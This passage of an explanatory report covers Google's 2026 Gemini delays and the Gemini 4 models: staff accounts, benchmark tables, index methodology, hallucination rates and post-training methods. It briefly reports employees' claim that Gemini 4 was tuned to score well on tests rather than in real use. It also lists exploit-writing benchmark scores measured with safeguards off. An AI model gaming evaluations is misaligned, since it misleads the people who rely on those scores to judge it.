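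Reuters concluded from its seven interviews that the reorganisation was part of an attempt to regain the lead in models, as The Business Times reported on 13 August. An engineer similarly told Nolan, from experience, that when something at Google underperforms badly, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and a new division of computing power. According to 一色, Reuters also reported that Brin was directing resources to research on recursive self-improvement, the goal for which SemiAnalysis thought Google lacked conviction.

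### What staff said about coding, morale and military work

One engineer told Nolan that Google's trouble with coding went back to the summer of 2025, when the company was protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT in chatbots while its rivals concentrated on coding and agents. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models gave Axios the same explanation.

If they were right about the date, Google was already neglecting coding some months before Gemini 3 took the lead. The neglect mattered more in 2026, when coding tools became the basis for other products. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, uses the technology behind its programming tool Claude Code to organise files and draft documents for people who do not program. By August Google acknowledged that it had to improve in coding and agents, and an engineer told Nolan that coding was now in "big focus". A laboratory can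 correct a wrong priority in its next model, which is one reason to doubt a forecast of permanent decline.

Google's size slowed the correction. Android Authority, in its account of the Bloomberg investigation, reported that teams in the cloud business, DeepMind, Android and elsewhere were all building their own AI coding tools, and that several layers of people had a say in preparing a model for release. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was releasing a wide range of models quickly.

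Employees were also tired. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said constant crunch time leads to burnout. Google had offered some staff large bonuses to stay, but employees told Nolan that the bonuses did not solve the problem. Some complained that Hassabis was rarely around, unlike Brin, who took a direct part in the work. Google disputed this, saying Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

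Google was also in conflict with some of its staff over military work. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, fearing that the military would use Gemini for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June after trying for months to change the company's mind. In May a group of London staff began a union campaign, the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service.

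It is hard to tell how much any of this slowed Gemini. Axios reported that poor morale was contributing to the delays, and that people who were leaving often mentioned the Pentagon deal when explaining why. Google denied that morale had harmed its models and that employees were leaving in large numbers because of the deal. Some of the burnout was clearly a result of Google being behind, since several employees blamed it on the effort to catch up. OpenAI also signed a similar agreement with the Pentagon and remained a leading lab. But Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance, so researchers who objected to Google's deal could join a leading rival.

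Staff also gave some support to SemiAnalysis's claim about chips. Android Authority reported that employees had to compete for computing power to use AI in their own work. According to 一色, CNBC and others had reported that some DeepMind researchers could not get enough compute for ambitious research. The first complaint is about running finished models and the second is about experiments, so neither establishes that Google was short of chips for training its next flagship. The staff who spoke to Fortune blamed the delay of 3.5 Pro on the low priority given to coding, not on a chip shortage.

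### How others read the same facts

Writing for the news site Semafor on the day SemiAnalysis published its verdict, Albergotti (2026) judged Google's models similarly but took a very different view of the company. In *Google doesn't need the LLM crown*, he put Google's best models about six months behind in coding and thought the company might never again have the leading large language model (LLM), the type of model Gemini is. But he thought this probably didn't matter, because Google could build AI into its email, maps, browser and phones, where people care whether a feature works and what it costs. He also thought that running the most powerful models for all those users would be extremely expensive, and that the world might not have enough computing power to do it.

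Hill-Smith told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on having the best models, while Google also owns the chips, the cloud and the applications, and could do very well without leading.

Tim O'Reilly developed the idea further in a comparison of Google with George Westinghouse, published on 8 August. Thomas Edison's direct current could not travel far. Westinghouse bought Nikola Tesla's patents for alternating current, lit the Chicago World's Fair with it in 1893, and carried power from Niagara to Buffalo in 1896. According to 一色's summary, O'Reilly combined this history with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's theory that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from dominating its most advanced sector. If freely downloadable models keep pushing prices down, the best models might become strategically vital but unprofitable on their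 own. Google would then do better to supply the infrastructure and offer cheap Flash models to as many people as possible.

O'Reilly offered this as another scenario that fitted the facts, and conceded that the comparison might be forced. His proposed test was whether TPUs help the rest of the economy become more productive; selling a lot of them would not be enough. He said that OpenAI, Anthropic and their customers were all still looking for productivity gains on that scale.

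Ilan Strauss made the strongest objection in a comment under the article. He argued that AI agents might take over the everyday tasks people now use Google for, leaving Google to supply models in the background. In that case Google could not rely on its billions of users to make up for a weaker model, because a rival's better agent might take those users away. The objection also applies to Albergotti's argument.

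It was also unclear whether Google had chosen to stop competing for the lead. Alberto thought it had never fully chosen anything. Quoted in oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026), he described Google as a federation that lacked the conviction either to overrule Hassabis in favour of coding agents or to reorganise around Hassabis's preferred approach. In October, Pichai told Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that the idea of a retreat was "very wrong" and that the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that Google could use the chips for frontier models. He had a new flagship to promote by then, but his statement is consistent with what Reuters had heard from insiders in August.

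Matt Birchler, who writes the blog Birchtree, rejected the SemiAnalysis forecast in August without relying on a theory of Google's strategy. He wrote that Google could release something extremely impressive "any day now" and that he would not count out any company that was still trying, unlike Apple, which had given up earlier in the year and adopted Gemini. He pointed out that barely a month earlier people had expected xAI to end up only selling server capacity, and it had since released a model that seemed quite good. Birchler had no inside information, but of the August interpretations, his was the most open to what Google did next.

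### Doubts about Gemini 4

Around the turn of October, shortly before Gemini 4 came out, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees doubted the new model too. People with direct access to the work said it did well on benchmarks but less well when staff used it, and that it struggled with certain coding tasks. One said it was not particularly good at front-end design, which determines how websites and apps look and feel. Two people thought Google had concentrated too much on test scores, a habit the industry calls "benchmaxxing". Edwin Chen, founder of the AI company Surge AI, compared this to a child doing well on a school admissions test, which does not guarantee success in the real world.

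Bloomberg also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Google had abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro. SemiAnalysis was therefore right about the outcome, though Google may not have made a final decision when the article appeared. Three days later, Fortune published a Google spokesperson's statement that the model was still in testing. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that training a model of this kind can cost up to $400 million.

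Some Google employees thought that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra models were improving faster, and that even the best version of Gemini 4 would trail them in some areas. Others thought that Google had caught up, and one person familiar with Gemini 4's development said there was a "large consensus" that the model was at the frontier. Even the sceptics' view was milder than SemiAnalysis's forecast, since a model can trail in some areas and still be among the best.

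Google told Bloomberg it would be inaccurate to say Gemini 4 was underperforming in areas such as coding. The week before, Kavukcuoglu had said at a conference that it was "a certainty" that Google would always be at the frontier. Pichai was a little more cautious after the launch, telling Kantrowitz that Google knew it still had to do better in "pockets" of coding.

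## How good are the Gemini 4 models?

Gemini 4 put Google back among the three leading AI developers in independent tests. Carbon, the second of the four models, took first place on the most popular general ranking at the end of October, but held it for three weeks at most. By 18 November Google was third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, although its newest model, Neon, led a separate ranking of coding agents. Some of Google's employees had feared that the models would do better in tests than at work, and it is harder to say whether they were right.

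### Releases and prices

Google announced the first two models well before most customers could use them.

| Model | Purpose | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Announced | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | Complex work with many steps | $2 / $10 until 30 November, then $4 / $20 | 30 September | 13 October |
| Carbon | The hardest and longest projects | $2 / $10 until 30 November, then $4 / $20 | 28 October | 9 November |
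| Hydrogen | Quick everyday tasks | $1.50 / $7.50 | 12 November | 12 November |
| Neon | Demanding work that comes up often | $3 / $15 | 18 November | 18 November |

Press reports often confuse the date Google announced Argon with the date it became widely available. Google announced the model on 30 September, writing only that it was "rolling out soon". The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reported that selected cybersecurity partners were getting it first. Developers, businesses and paying subscribers got access on 13 October. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* dates Argon to 1 October, probably because it was already past midnight in India when Google announced it.

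Carbon followed the same pattern. Atom Heart Magazine's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) dates Carbon's general release to 10 November, but Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reported that it came out later on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was 9 November in the United States. Google is said to have released four models in seven weeks, but that period starts with Argon's announcement. Neon's general release came just over five weeks after Argon's.

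Even after general release, not everyone could use every model. According to a Google slide reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Carbon requires Google AI Ultra, the top plan; Neon requires Pro or Ultra; and only Hydrogen is open to everyone. The slide leaves out Argon, which Neon replaced five weeks after its general release.

Customers pay separately for input tokens, which they send to the model, and output tokens, which the model writes, including those it uses to reason before answering. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) and later reports on Carbon describe an introductory discount of half the full price, which made Carbon cheaper per token than the smaller Neon until the end of November. Since 1 December Neon has been 25% cheaper than Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 for input and $50 for output, two and a half times Carbon's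 full price.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use, because it may need many more tokens than another model for the same task. Carbon cost $7.76 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, more than OpenAI's Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Carbon was still several dollars cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

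Google has published less about the later models than about Argon. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's public *Model cards* list had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon. Most of what Google has disclosed about those three therefore comes from announcements and tables of results, which companies write partly to sell their products.

### Google's own results

Google emphasized computer security most when it announced Carbon. The first three rows below are scores Pichai highlighted in a post on X, quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*. The other rows come from the longer comparison that Google DeepMind published.

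| Test | What the model has to do | Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find security flaws in real software | 88.2% | 85.4% | – |
| ExploitGym | Turn a flaw into a working attack | 54.8% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| CWE-bench | Repair security flaws | 71.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| GraphWalks | Trace connections through a very long text | 96.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% |
| OSWorld-2.1 | Operate a computer | 81.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
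| FrontierSWE 2 | Complete long software projects | 61.2% | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending-machine business | $16,484 | $15,515 | $9,235 |

Carbon's clearest lead in the three security tests was on ExploitGym, where it scored more than 12 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. It led by about three points on the other two, and Google gave no SEC-bench Pro score for any Anthropic model. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* adds that these tests ran without Carbon's usual safeguards. They measure what the model can do, and an ordinary customer who asked it to attack a system should get much less help.

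In the full comparison of 17 tests, Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 14, tied with Astra on a mathematics test, and lost on OSWorld-2.1 and FrontierSWE 2. But several of the wins are tiny. On SWE-sweep, a coding test, Carbon scored 9.6% and Astra 9.5%, and on the Vals Index, which covers work in areas such as finance, law and coding, Carbon led Opus 5.5 by 70.4% to 70.2%. Customers probably wouldn't notice either difference, but they might well notice the one on GraphWalks if they often gave the model hundreds of thousands of tokens to read at once.

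Carbon's results on long tasks are mixed. In Vending-Bench 2, a model manages stock, prices and suppliers over a simulated year and is scored on the money in the bank at the end. Carbon made about 6% more than Astra and nearly 80% more than Opus 5.5, but it came behind both on the software projects in FrontierSWE 2. Some of the other vending rankings are odd. Google's cheap Hydrogen finished with $14,549, more than Argon or Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did better than Opus. Doing well on the vending test probably takes a narrower set of skills than most long jobs require, so FrontierSWE 2 is better evidence of whether Google has caught up in coding.

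Neon's coding scores depend heavily on its *harness*, the program that passes a model its instructions, lets it run tools and returns the results. On SWE-sweep, when each company used its own harness, Neon scored 39.0%, against 10.1% for Opus 5.5 and 8.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. When all three used the same simple harness, Neon scored 12.8%, Opus 3.6% and Sol 11.6%. Neon's lead over Sol shrank from more than 30 points to about one. Much of the larger lead therefore comes from combining Neon with Google's harness, though programmers who use Google's own tools may get the full benefit.

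In the same results, Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead of Neon on two other coding tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1. Google chose not to compare Neon with the strongest rivals available by then, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is reasonable for a mid-priced model, but the table therefore cannot show whether Google was leading.

### How the Artificial Analysis index works

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, which makes its ranking better evidence than the results a developer chooses to publish. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories that count equally. The weights below are for version 5.0.1, from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

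| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Most of these tests require a finished piece of work rather than a short answer. In AA-Briefcase, a model gets the files of a business project lasting several weeks, including emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and has to produce documents from them. In FrontierCode, it changes the code of real open-source projects and gets no credit for a task if it fails any essential check. GDP.pdf gives credit only for answers that meet all of the experts' criteria. Artificial Analysis found that the best model in September, GPT-6 Astra, did so on 33.2% of the tasks.

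Other AI models do some of the marking. The firm uses one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge which of two AA-Briefcase submissions is better, so that no single developer's model judges everything. It turns the results into a rating like those used in chess, then converts that rating to a scale from 0 to 1 before adding it to the index.

Because of the weights, a model that improves by 10 percentage points on FrontierCode gains 1.5 points on the index, while the same improvement on GDP.pdf adds only 0.5. Two models with the same total can therefore have different strengths. The index mainly covers English text, and Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately.

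### Carbon's first place

When Google announced Carbon, the model had 59 points, one more than Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra. It had the best score on four of the nine tests. Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, had 50 points, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 had 34, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Less than two months earlier, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) had reported that Google's flagship had still not appeared.

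Carbon had clear weaknesses even after it gave Google the overall lead. Tom's Hardware noted that Muse Wonder, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were all better at knowledge work, and that Carbon was worse at programming than Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Carbon was still second best at programming, the skill Google's staff blamed for the summer's delays.

Artificial Analysis had changed its method a day earlier. Hospodářské noviny called it the most radical change since the ranking began, and wrote that a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks suited expensive American models. Chinese open models lost tens of percent of their scores overnight. There is good reason to keep tasks secret, because developers can't train models on questions they have never seen. But the new method means Carbon's 59 isn't directly comparable with an older model's score from the week before. In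 *AA Intelligence Index*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka also warns against comparing scores from different versions of the index.

The new method did not favour all of Google's models. Argon had matched GPT-6 Astra on the old version, and on 30 September Artificial Analysis declared Google "back as one of the top three labs". On the new version, which uses harder tests, Argon scored 50, seven points behind Astra. Carbon did well on the harder tests from the start.

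Hardly anyone could use Carbon during most of the time it ranked first. Google initially gave it to a small group of cybersecurity specialists, then planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program, which had about 650 partners. Subscribers and developers got Carbon on 9 November, but Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, earlier that day. Carbon's first place was evidence of what Google could build, but it was of little practical benefit to most customers.

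### Hallucination rates

Gemini 4 differs most from its rivals in how often it guesses. AA-Omniscience, one of the nine tests in the index, has 3,000 factual questions, and a model can either answer or decline each one. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and declined questions combined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of all the questions wrongly.

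In late October Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 4% for Argon, 11% for Carbon and 50% for Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort, had a rate of 59% in November. Argon was the model least likely to hallucinate, although Tom's Hardware said it was Carbon. Carbon led on a separate score that combines knowledge and restraint.

Argon's figure also depends on the version of the test. Before Artificial Analysis updated the test, Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported a rate of 15% for Argon at launch, compared with 54% for GPT-6 Astra. Argon was far more cautious than its main rival on both versions.

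The combined score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and admitting to not knowing earns nothing. If *a* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *h* is its hallucination rate, the score is 100 × (*a* − *h* × (1 − *a*)). Carbon scored 54 with a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined the rest.

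A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the original version of the test. It answered 53% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions have changed since, so the comparison is rough. But with its own accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate, Carbon would have scored only about 22. Most of Google's improvement seems to come from Carbon more often declining to answer when it would otherwise guess wrong, rather than from answering many more questions correctly.

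Carbon's restraint was enough to put it first on the Intelligence Index in October. The hallucination rate makes up 5% of the index, so a model that never guessed wrongly would get five points for it. Carbon gets about 4.5 points for its rate of 11%, and Opus 5.5 gets 2.5 for its rate of 50%. That difference of about two points is larger than Carbon's published lead of one, so without this part of the index Opus 5.5 would have been level with Carbon or slightly ahead.

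Many users would want an index to reward models for admitting ignorance, especially lawyers or doctors, for whom a confident false answer can be worse than none. But the calculation shows that a one-point lead means little, since a firm that gave slightly less weight to admitting ignorance would have put Anthropic first on the same results.

Google's own figures on false claims do not always match this ranking. The New Indian Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon with focus on coding, cybersecurity* reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in Google's internal tests. On AA-Omniscience, however, Carbon's hallucination rate was nearly three times Argon's. These results can both be true, because a model may describe its own work more accurately and still guess more readily at trivia questions. Accuracy about its own work would matter more to a customer who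 leaves an agent running for hours, but outsiders can check only the AA-Omniscience result.

### The rankings in November

Hydrogen came out on 12 November. At its default setting it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than Argon, and at its highest setting it scored 54, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, A Faster AI Model For Everyone* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work with command-line tools, Hydrogen scored 57%, while Google's previous fast model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 18.2%, according to Kumari's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5, the Anthropic model Google compared Hydrogen with, scored higher, at 63.9%.

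Neon raised Google's best index score to 61 six days later. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports that this put Google only third overall. Artificial Analysis had placed OpenAI second after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was almost certainly first. A small revision of the index had meanwhile raised Carbon and Opus 5.5 by one point each, to 60 and 59.

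Neon improves on Carbon more in speed and cost than in ability. At the "high" setting it scored the same as Carbon, wrote about 110 tokens a second instead of 57, and cost $6.44 per task instead of $7.76. Artificial Analysis therefore put the saving at about 17%, whereas Google claimed 32% at that setting. Neon gains the extra point only at the slower "xhigh" setting.

Google had been weak at coding, but Neon took first place on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index with 58.6 points. About two weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware had noted Carbon's shortcomings at programming. Neon also ranked second on the Vals Index and on Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI agents.

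A second general ranking, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, was less favourable to Google. It combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. No Gemini 4 model had therefore taken first place on this scale, even while Carbon led the other index. Epoch may have had little chance to test Carbon while Google restricted access to it. On 17 November, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

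Google therefore ranked third among AI developers at the start of December. The gap is hard to express as one number because the two indexes use different tests and scales. But Google also had the leading coding agent, and its overall position was much stronger than in August.

### What users thought

Rankings based on people's choices are one way to check whether Google had trained its models to pass tests. On WebDev Arena, Arena.ai's blind ranking for web programming, Carbon gained 89 points and came fourth. This was clear progress, since Gemini 3.5 Flash had been tenth in May, but fourth place gives some support to the employee who told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 was not particularly good at front-end design.

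Individual reviewers also liked the later models better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, was unenthusiastic about Argon but more positive about Neon. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the competing Grok models, also praised Neon. Reviewers can notice faults that benchmarks miss, such as an irritating manner or a habit of ignoring instructions. But early reviewers mostly try a model on their own kind of work, and they can't learn in a few days how it behaves on projects that last for weeks.

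Google's page on Gemini 4 quotes many satisfied customers. The document-storage company Box found Argon 14% more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the makers of an AI research agent found it 1.5 times as fast as comparable models, at a quarter of the cost per task. These results come from practical work, but Google chose which comments to publish. Box also compared Argon with a Google model from February, which shows that Gemini improved but not whether Box would have done better with Claude or GPT.

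Google engineers who used Argon in Antigravity, the company's coding tool, submitted over 35% more code written with agents, and the company had to reverse nearly a third fewer changes. The drop in reversals matters more, because a tool that merely produced more bad code would have increased them. The Chrome team used Argon to separate the core code for handling web pages from an old folder of about six million lines of code, and finished months of work in weeks.

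This is a serious answer to the complaint that the model did well only on benchmarks. But Google measured its own staff with its own tool and did not report how the same engineers would have done with a competitor's model. Its Chrome engineers did compare Carbon with outside models, and found Carbon ten times better at producing high-quality patches for security flaws. Google did not name those models, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

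### Usage

The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in August 2026, while Google was struggling to release a flagship model. That growth is not evidence of Gemini 4's quality, because Google did not announce Argon until the end of September.

The number of monthly users is also a poor measure of quality. Someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who works with the model all day, and Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its phones, email and search engine. The figure is good evidence of Google's reach and supports the argument, common in August, that the company could do well without the best model.

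Traffic from developers is somewhat better evidence, because they can usually switch to another company's model more easily. Gemini's API traffic grew 40% in the third quarter, adding about 9 billion tokens a minute, one and a half times the increase in either of the previous two quarters. But the quarter ended on 30 September, the day Google announced Argon, so this growth also came before Gemini 4. Token counts can also mislead, because they rise when a model reasons for longer, even if customers give it no more work.

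Most people who use Gemini now use Hydrogen, which runs the free Gemini app and Google Search, rather than the models that compete for first place. Hydrogen's best index score is 54, seven points below Neon's. For these users, Hydrogen's release probably mattered more than Carbon's short time at the top.

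## How did Google build Gemini 4 so soon after the slump?

Google was already training Gemini 4 when SemiAnalysis wrote it off. On 22 July, two weeks before the reorganisation and 16 days before the August article, Pichai told investors that Google had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4. Google had finished pre-training by 24 September, according to DonanımHaber's *Google’ın Türk yapay zeka lideri açıkladı*, which covered a talk by Kavukcuoglu at an event held by the technology publication The Information. He said his team was now working on performance and reliability. Google announced Argon on 30 September, ten weeks after Pichai's statement.

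Pichai did not say when pretraining had begun, so by July it could have been running for days or months. Either way, a lot of work must have come before it, because a company doesn't commit this many chips to a model until it has prepared the data, settled the design and tested it on smaller models.

The July statement is stronger evidence than anything Google has said since, because Pichai made it before he could know how the model would turn out. Most of Google's other explanations date from the autumn, after the model had succeeded. Pichai was also speaking to investors, and a false claim about such an important project could have got the company into legal trouble.

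### A larger base model

Later in the same call, analysts pressed Pichai on Google's position (Alphabet, 2026). He conceded that Google had to improve at coding, which The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* called unusually candid. He then said that competing at the next frontier would take "much larger base models", and that Gemini 4 would be one.

A base model is what pretraining produces, before any post-training. A larger one has more adjustable numbers and can usually learn more from its data, but it costs much more to train. A common rule of thumb is that the computation grows in proportion to the model's size multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, needs about nine times as much computation. Pichai gave no figures for Gemini 4.

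His remark may also explain part of the slump. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models* noted that Gemini 3.5 Pro did not seem to be part of Google's plan for monthly releases, although Google said it was testing the model. If managers had already decided that the older base model was too small, they had little reason to keep spending on 3.5 Pro. Google would then have looked weakest to outsiders while it was working hardest on the replacement. Kavukcuoglu said in September that Google had taken a step back in this period and concentrated on the faster Flash models.

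The Flash models also gave Google practice. Pichai told analysts that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored more than ten points higher than 3.5 Flash on a coding test while using fewer tokens. In an early September podcast interview quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, Kavukcuoglu said that work since Gemini 3 had taught his team how to train an agent that can write software with people, and that progress had sped up afterwards. Google could then apply those lessons to a much larger base model.

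Kavukcuoglu would not discuss changes to Gemini's architecture, or internal design, but he said the basic steps of building a model, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, had changed less than the work people now expect models to do. An unpublished design improvement could still account for some of Gemini 4's progress, and outsiders can't tell how much.

### Computing power and the pace of releases

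Pichai said in July that Google was applying "a lot of our compute and effort" to Gemini 4. He said Google first sets aside the TPUs it needs to compete in developing the most advanced AI, then allocates the rest to Search, YouTube and the cloud business.

This seems to conflict with SemiAnalysis's view that Google was putting chip sales ahead of its own models, but Pichai gave no numbers. Reports that some DeepMind researchers could not get enough chips for ambitious experiments don't contradict him, since a very large pretraining run leaves fewer chips for other projects.

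Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said that Google would also rent more computing capacity from other firms in the third quarter while it built its own. Pichai said this was mainly to support some very large cloud customers. Moving customers onto rented computers could have left more of Google's own chips for Gemini, though neither executive said that it had.

Pichai had also said in advance that Gemini 4 would be a baseline on which Google would build further models, at a pace of almost one a month. Google then announced Carbon four weeks after Argon, and Hydrogen and Neon within three weeks of Carbon. According to ifanr, Google adapted both Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon. Adapting a finished model takes far less time and computing power than pretraining a new one, so the November releases are poor evidence of how quickly Google could produce a Gemini 5.

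### Parallel teams and the new leadership

Google also works on several generations of Gemini at once. ifanr, drawing on two podcast interviews with Kavukcuoglu, reports that while one group polishes the next release, two other teams are developing the two generations after it.

With this arrangement, releases can come much more often than any one team could manage. If each generation took a year and three teams started four months apart, Google would release a new generation every four months. But the teams compete for chips, and a team that starts early can't use everything the others learn later.

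ifanr concluded that Gemini 4 had at least a year of continuous work behind it. That is plausible, but Kavukcuoglu's own words support it only indirectly. In the September interview he said that many of the things Google had done in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 went back "like a year or more". He was not talking about Gemini 4, though it would be odd if a more ambitious model had a shorter history.

*Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (Schillings, 2026), a conference talk from before the reorganisation, gives some support to this account. Benoit Schillings, a vice president of research at DeepMind, said his team's job was to find the technology that would improve Gemini one month to one year ahead. This evidence also comes from Google, but Schillings gave the talk before there was a comeback to explain.

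Kavukcuoglu gave a somewhat later starting point in an interview with the Financial Times at the end of November. In Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, a Spanish version of the interview, he denies that a sudden change had fixed everything. He said that six or seven months earlier Google had identified the investments it needed, and that they had gradually produced results. That puts the decisions in April or May, about the time Sergey Brin told DeepMind's staff that they had to move faster.

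The August reorganisation can't have produced the base model, since pretraining had started before it. Kavukcuoglu himself has a stronger claim to credit. He had been overseeing model development for more than a year, and in 2025 he moved from London to Mountain View to be closer to Google's leaders, especially Brin. But he also shares responsibility for the failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Dean and Vinyals deserve some of the credit for Gemini 4, because they were still leading Gemini when pretraining began. Shazeer, who left in June, also deserves some if the important decisions date from the spring.

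The new structure may have helped with the later stages. According to ifanr, Google's cloud executives hoped Kavukcuoglu would ease the internal tension over TPUs. He is still Google's chief AI architect, so he can settle disputes between the teams that design chips, run the cloud and build products. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that some competition for computing power was inevitable but was not a zero-sum game. He also said Brin works with the researchers every day.

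Kavukcuoglu named new staff as another strength, saying that Google was still attracting impressive people from outside. People who joined after the June and August departures probably arrived too late to shape the base model. They could have contributed to post-training, especially reinforcement learning, where SemiAnalysis had reported heavy losses, but his remark was too general to show that they did.

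### Training on the work of Google's engineers

Melvin Johnson gave the most detailed account of the post-training in a talk at the AI Engineer CODE conference on 12 November. According to ifanr, he said that about 100,000 Google employees write code with Antigravity every day. His team used their work to choose between versions of Gemini and to produce new training material.

The team would first train several candidate models and release them inside Google for blind tests. Engineers used the candidates in their current work without knowing which was which, and picked the one they found most helpful. It is much harder to tailor a model to the unpredictable daily work of thousands of people than to the fixed questions of a public benchmark.

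Johnson's team also collected the failures. It looked for the step where a model got stuck while editing several files, or the change that broke something that had worked. The team then turned these cases into new training tasks, with rules for grading them. Suppose a model renames a function in one file but leaves the old name in two other files that use it. The team could restore the earlier code, repeat the request, and award full marks only if all three files still work together.

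Google's own engineers are especially useful for this because the company controls their code. Pichai told analysts that no data from Google's business customers flows back into the models, but according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Google can use private users' Antigravity tasks for training unless they turn off the sharing of usage data.

This method might teach a model to work especially well with Google's tools and habits. That would help explain why Neon's coding lead shrank so much without Google's harness, although Claude also did worse without Anthropic's.

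Johnson's account is also hard to reconcile with some employees' complaint to Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did better in tests than in use. His team should have noticed such problems early through blind tests. Perhaps they did not have enough time to act on them before Argon. Reviewers did prefer the later models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

### Why Google drops tasks that Gemini has solved

Johnson's team replaces tasks that Gemini has solved because the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the size of each adjustment to the model depends on how far an attempt's score is above or below the average for all attempts at the same task.

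Take eight attempts at a programming task, where a working program scores 1 and a broken one scores 0.

| Working programs | Average score | Difference for each working program | Difference for each broken program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight programs work or all eight fail, every difference is zero, and Google has paid for eight attempts without any benefit.

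Ignoring their signs, the eight differences add up to 4 when half the programs work and only 1.75 when one does. So in this example, the tasks the model solves about half the time are the most useful, and they become less useful as the model improves. The example shows the general principle, and Google's exact algorithm may differ.

A more detailed grading scheme can keep a task useful for longer. Besides checking that a program works, Johnson's team grades how it handles unusual inputs, how well the code is written, whether the model changed more than it needed to, and how easy the code will be to maintain. Suppose all eight programs pass their tests, but four are tidy and score 1 while four are messy and score 0.6. The average is 0.8, so the tidy ones are 0.2 above it and the messy ones 0.2 below. The model can still learn to write better code from that difference, whereas under pass-or-fail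 grading all eight would score the same and it would learn nothing from them.

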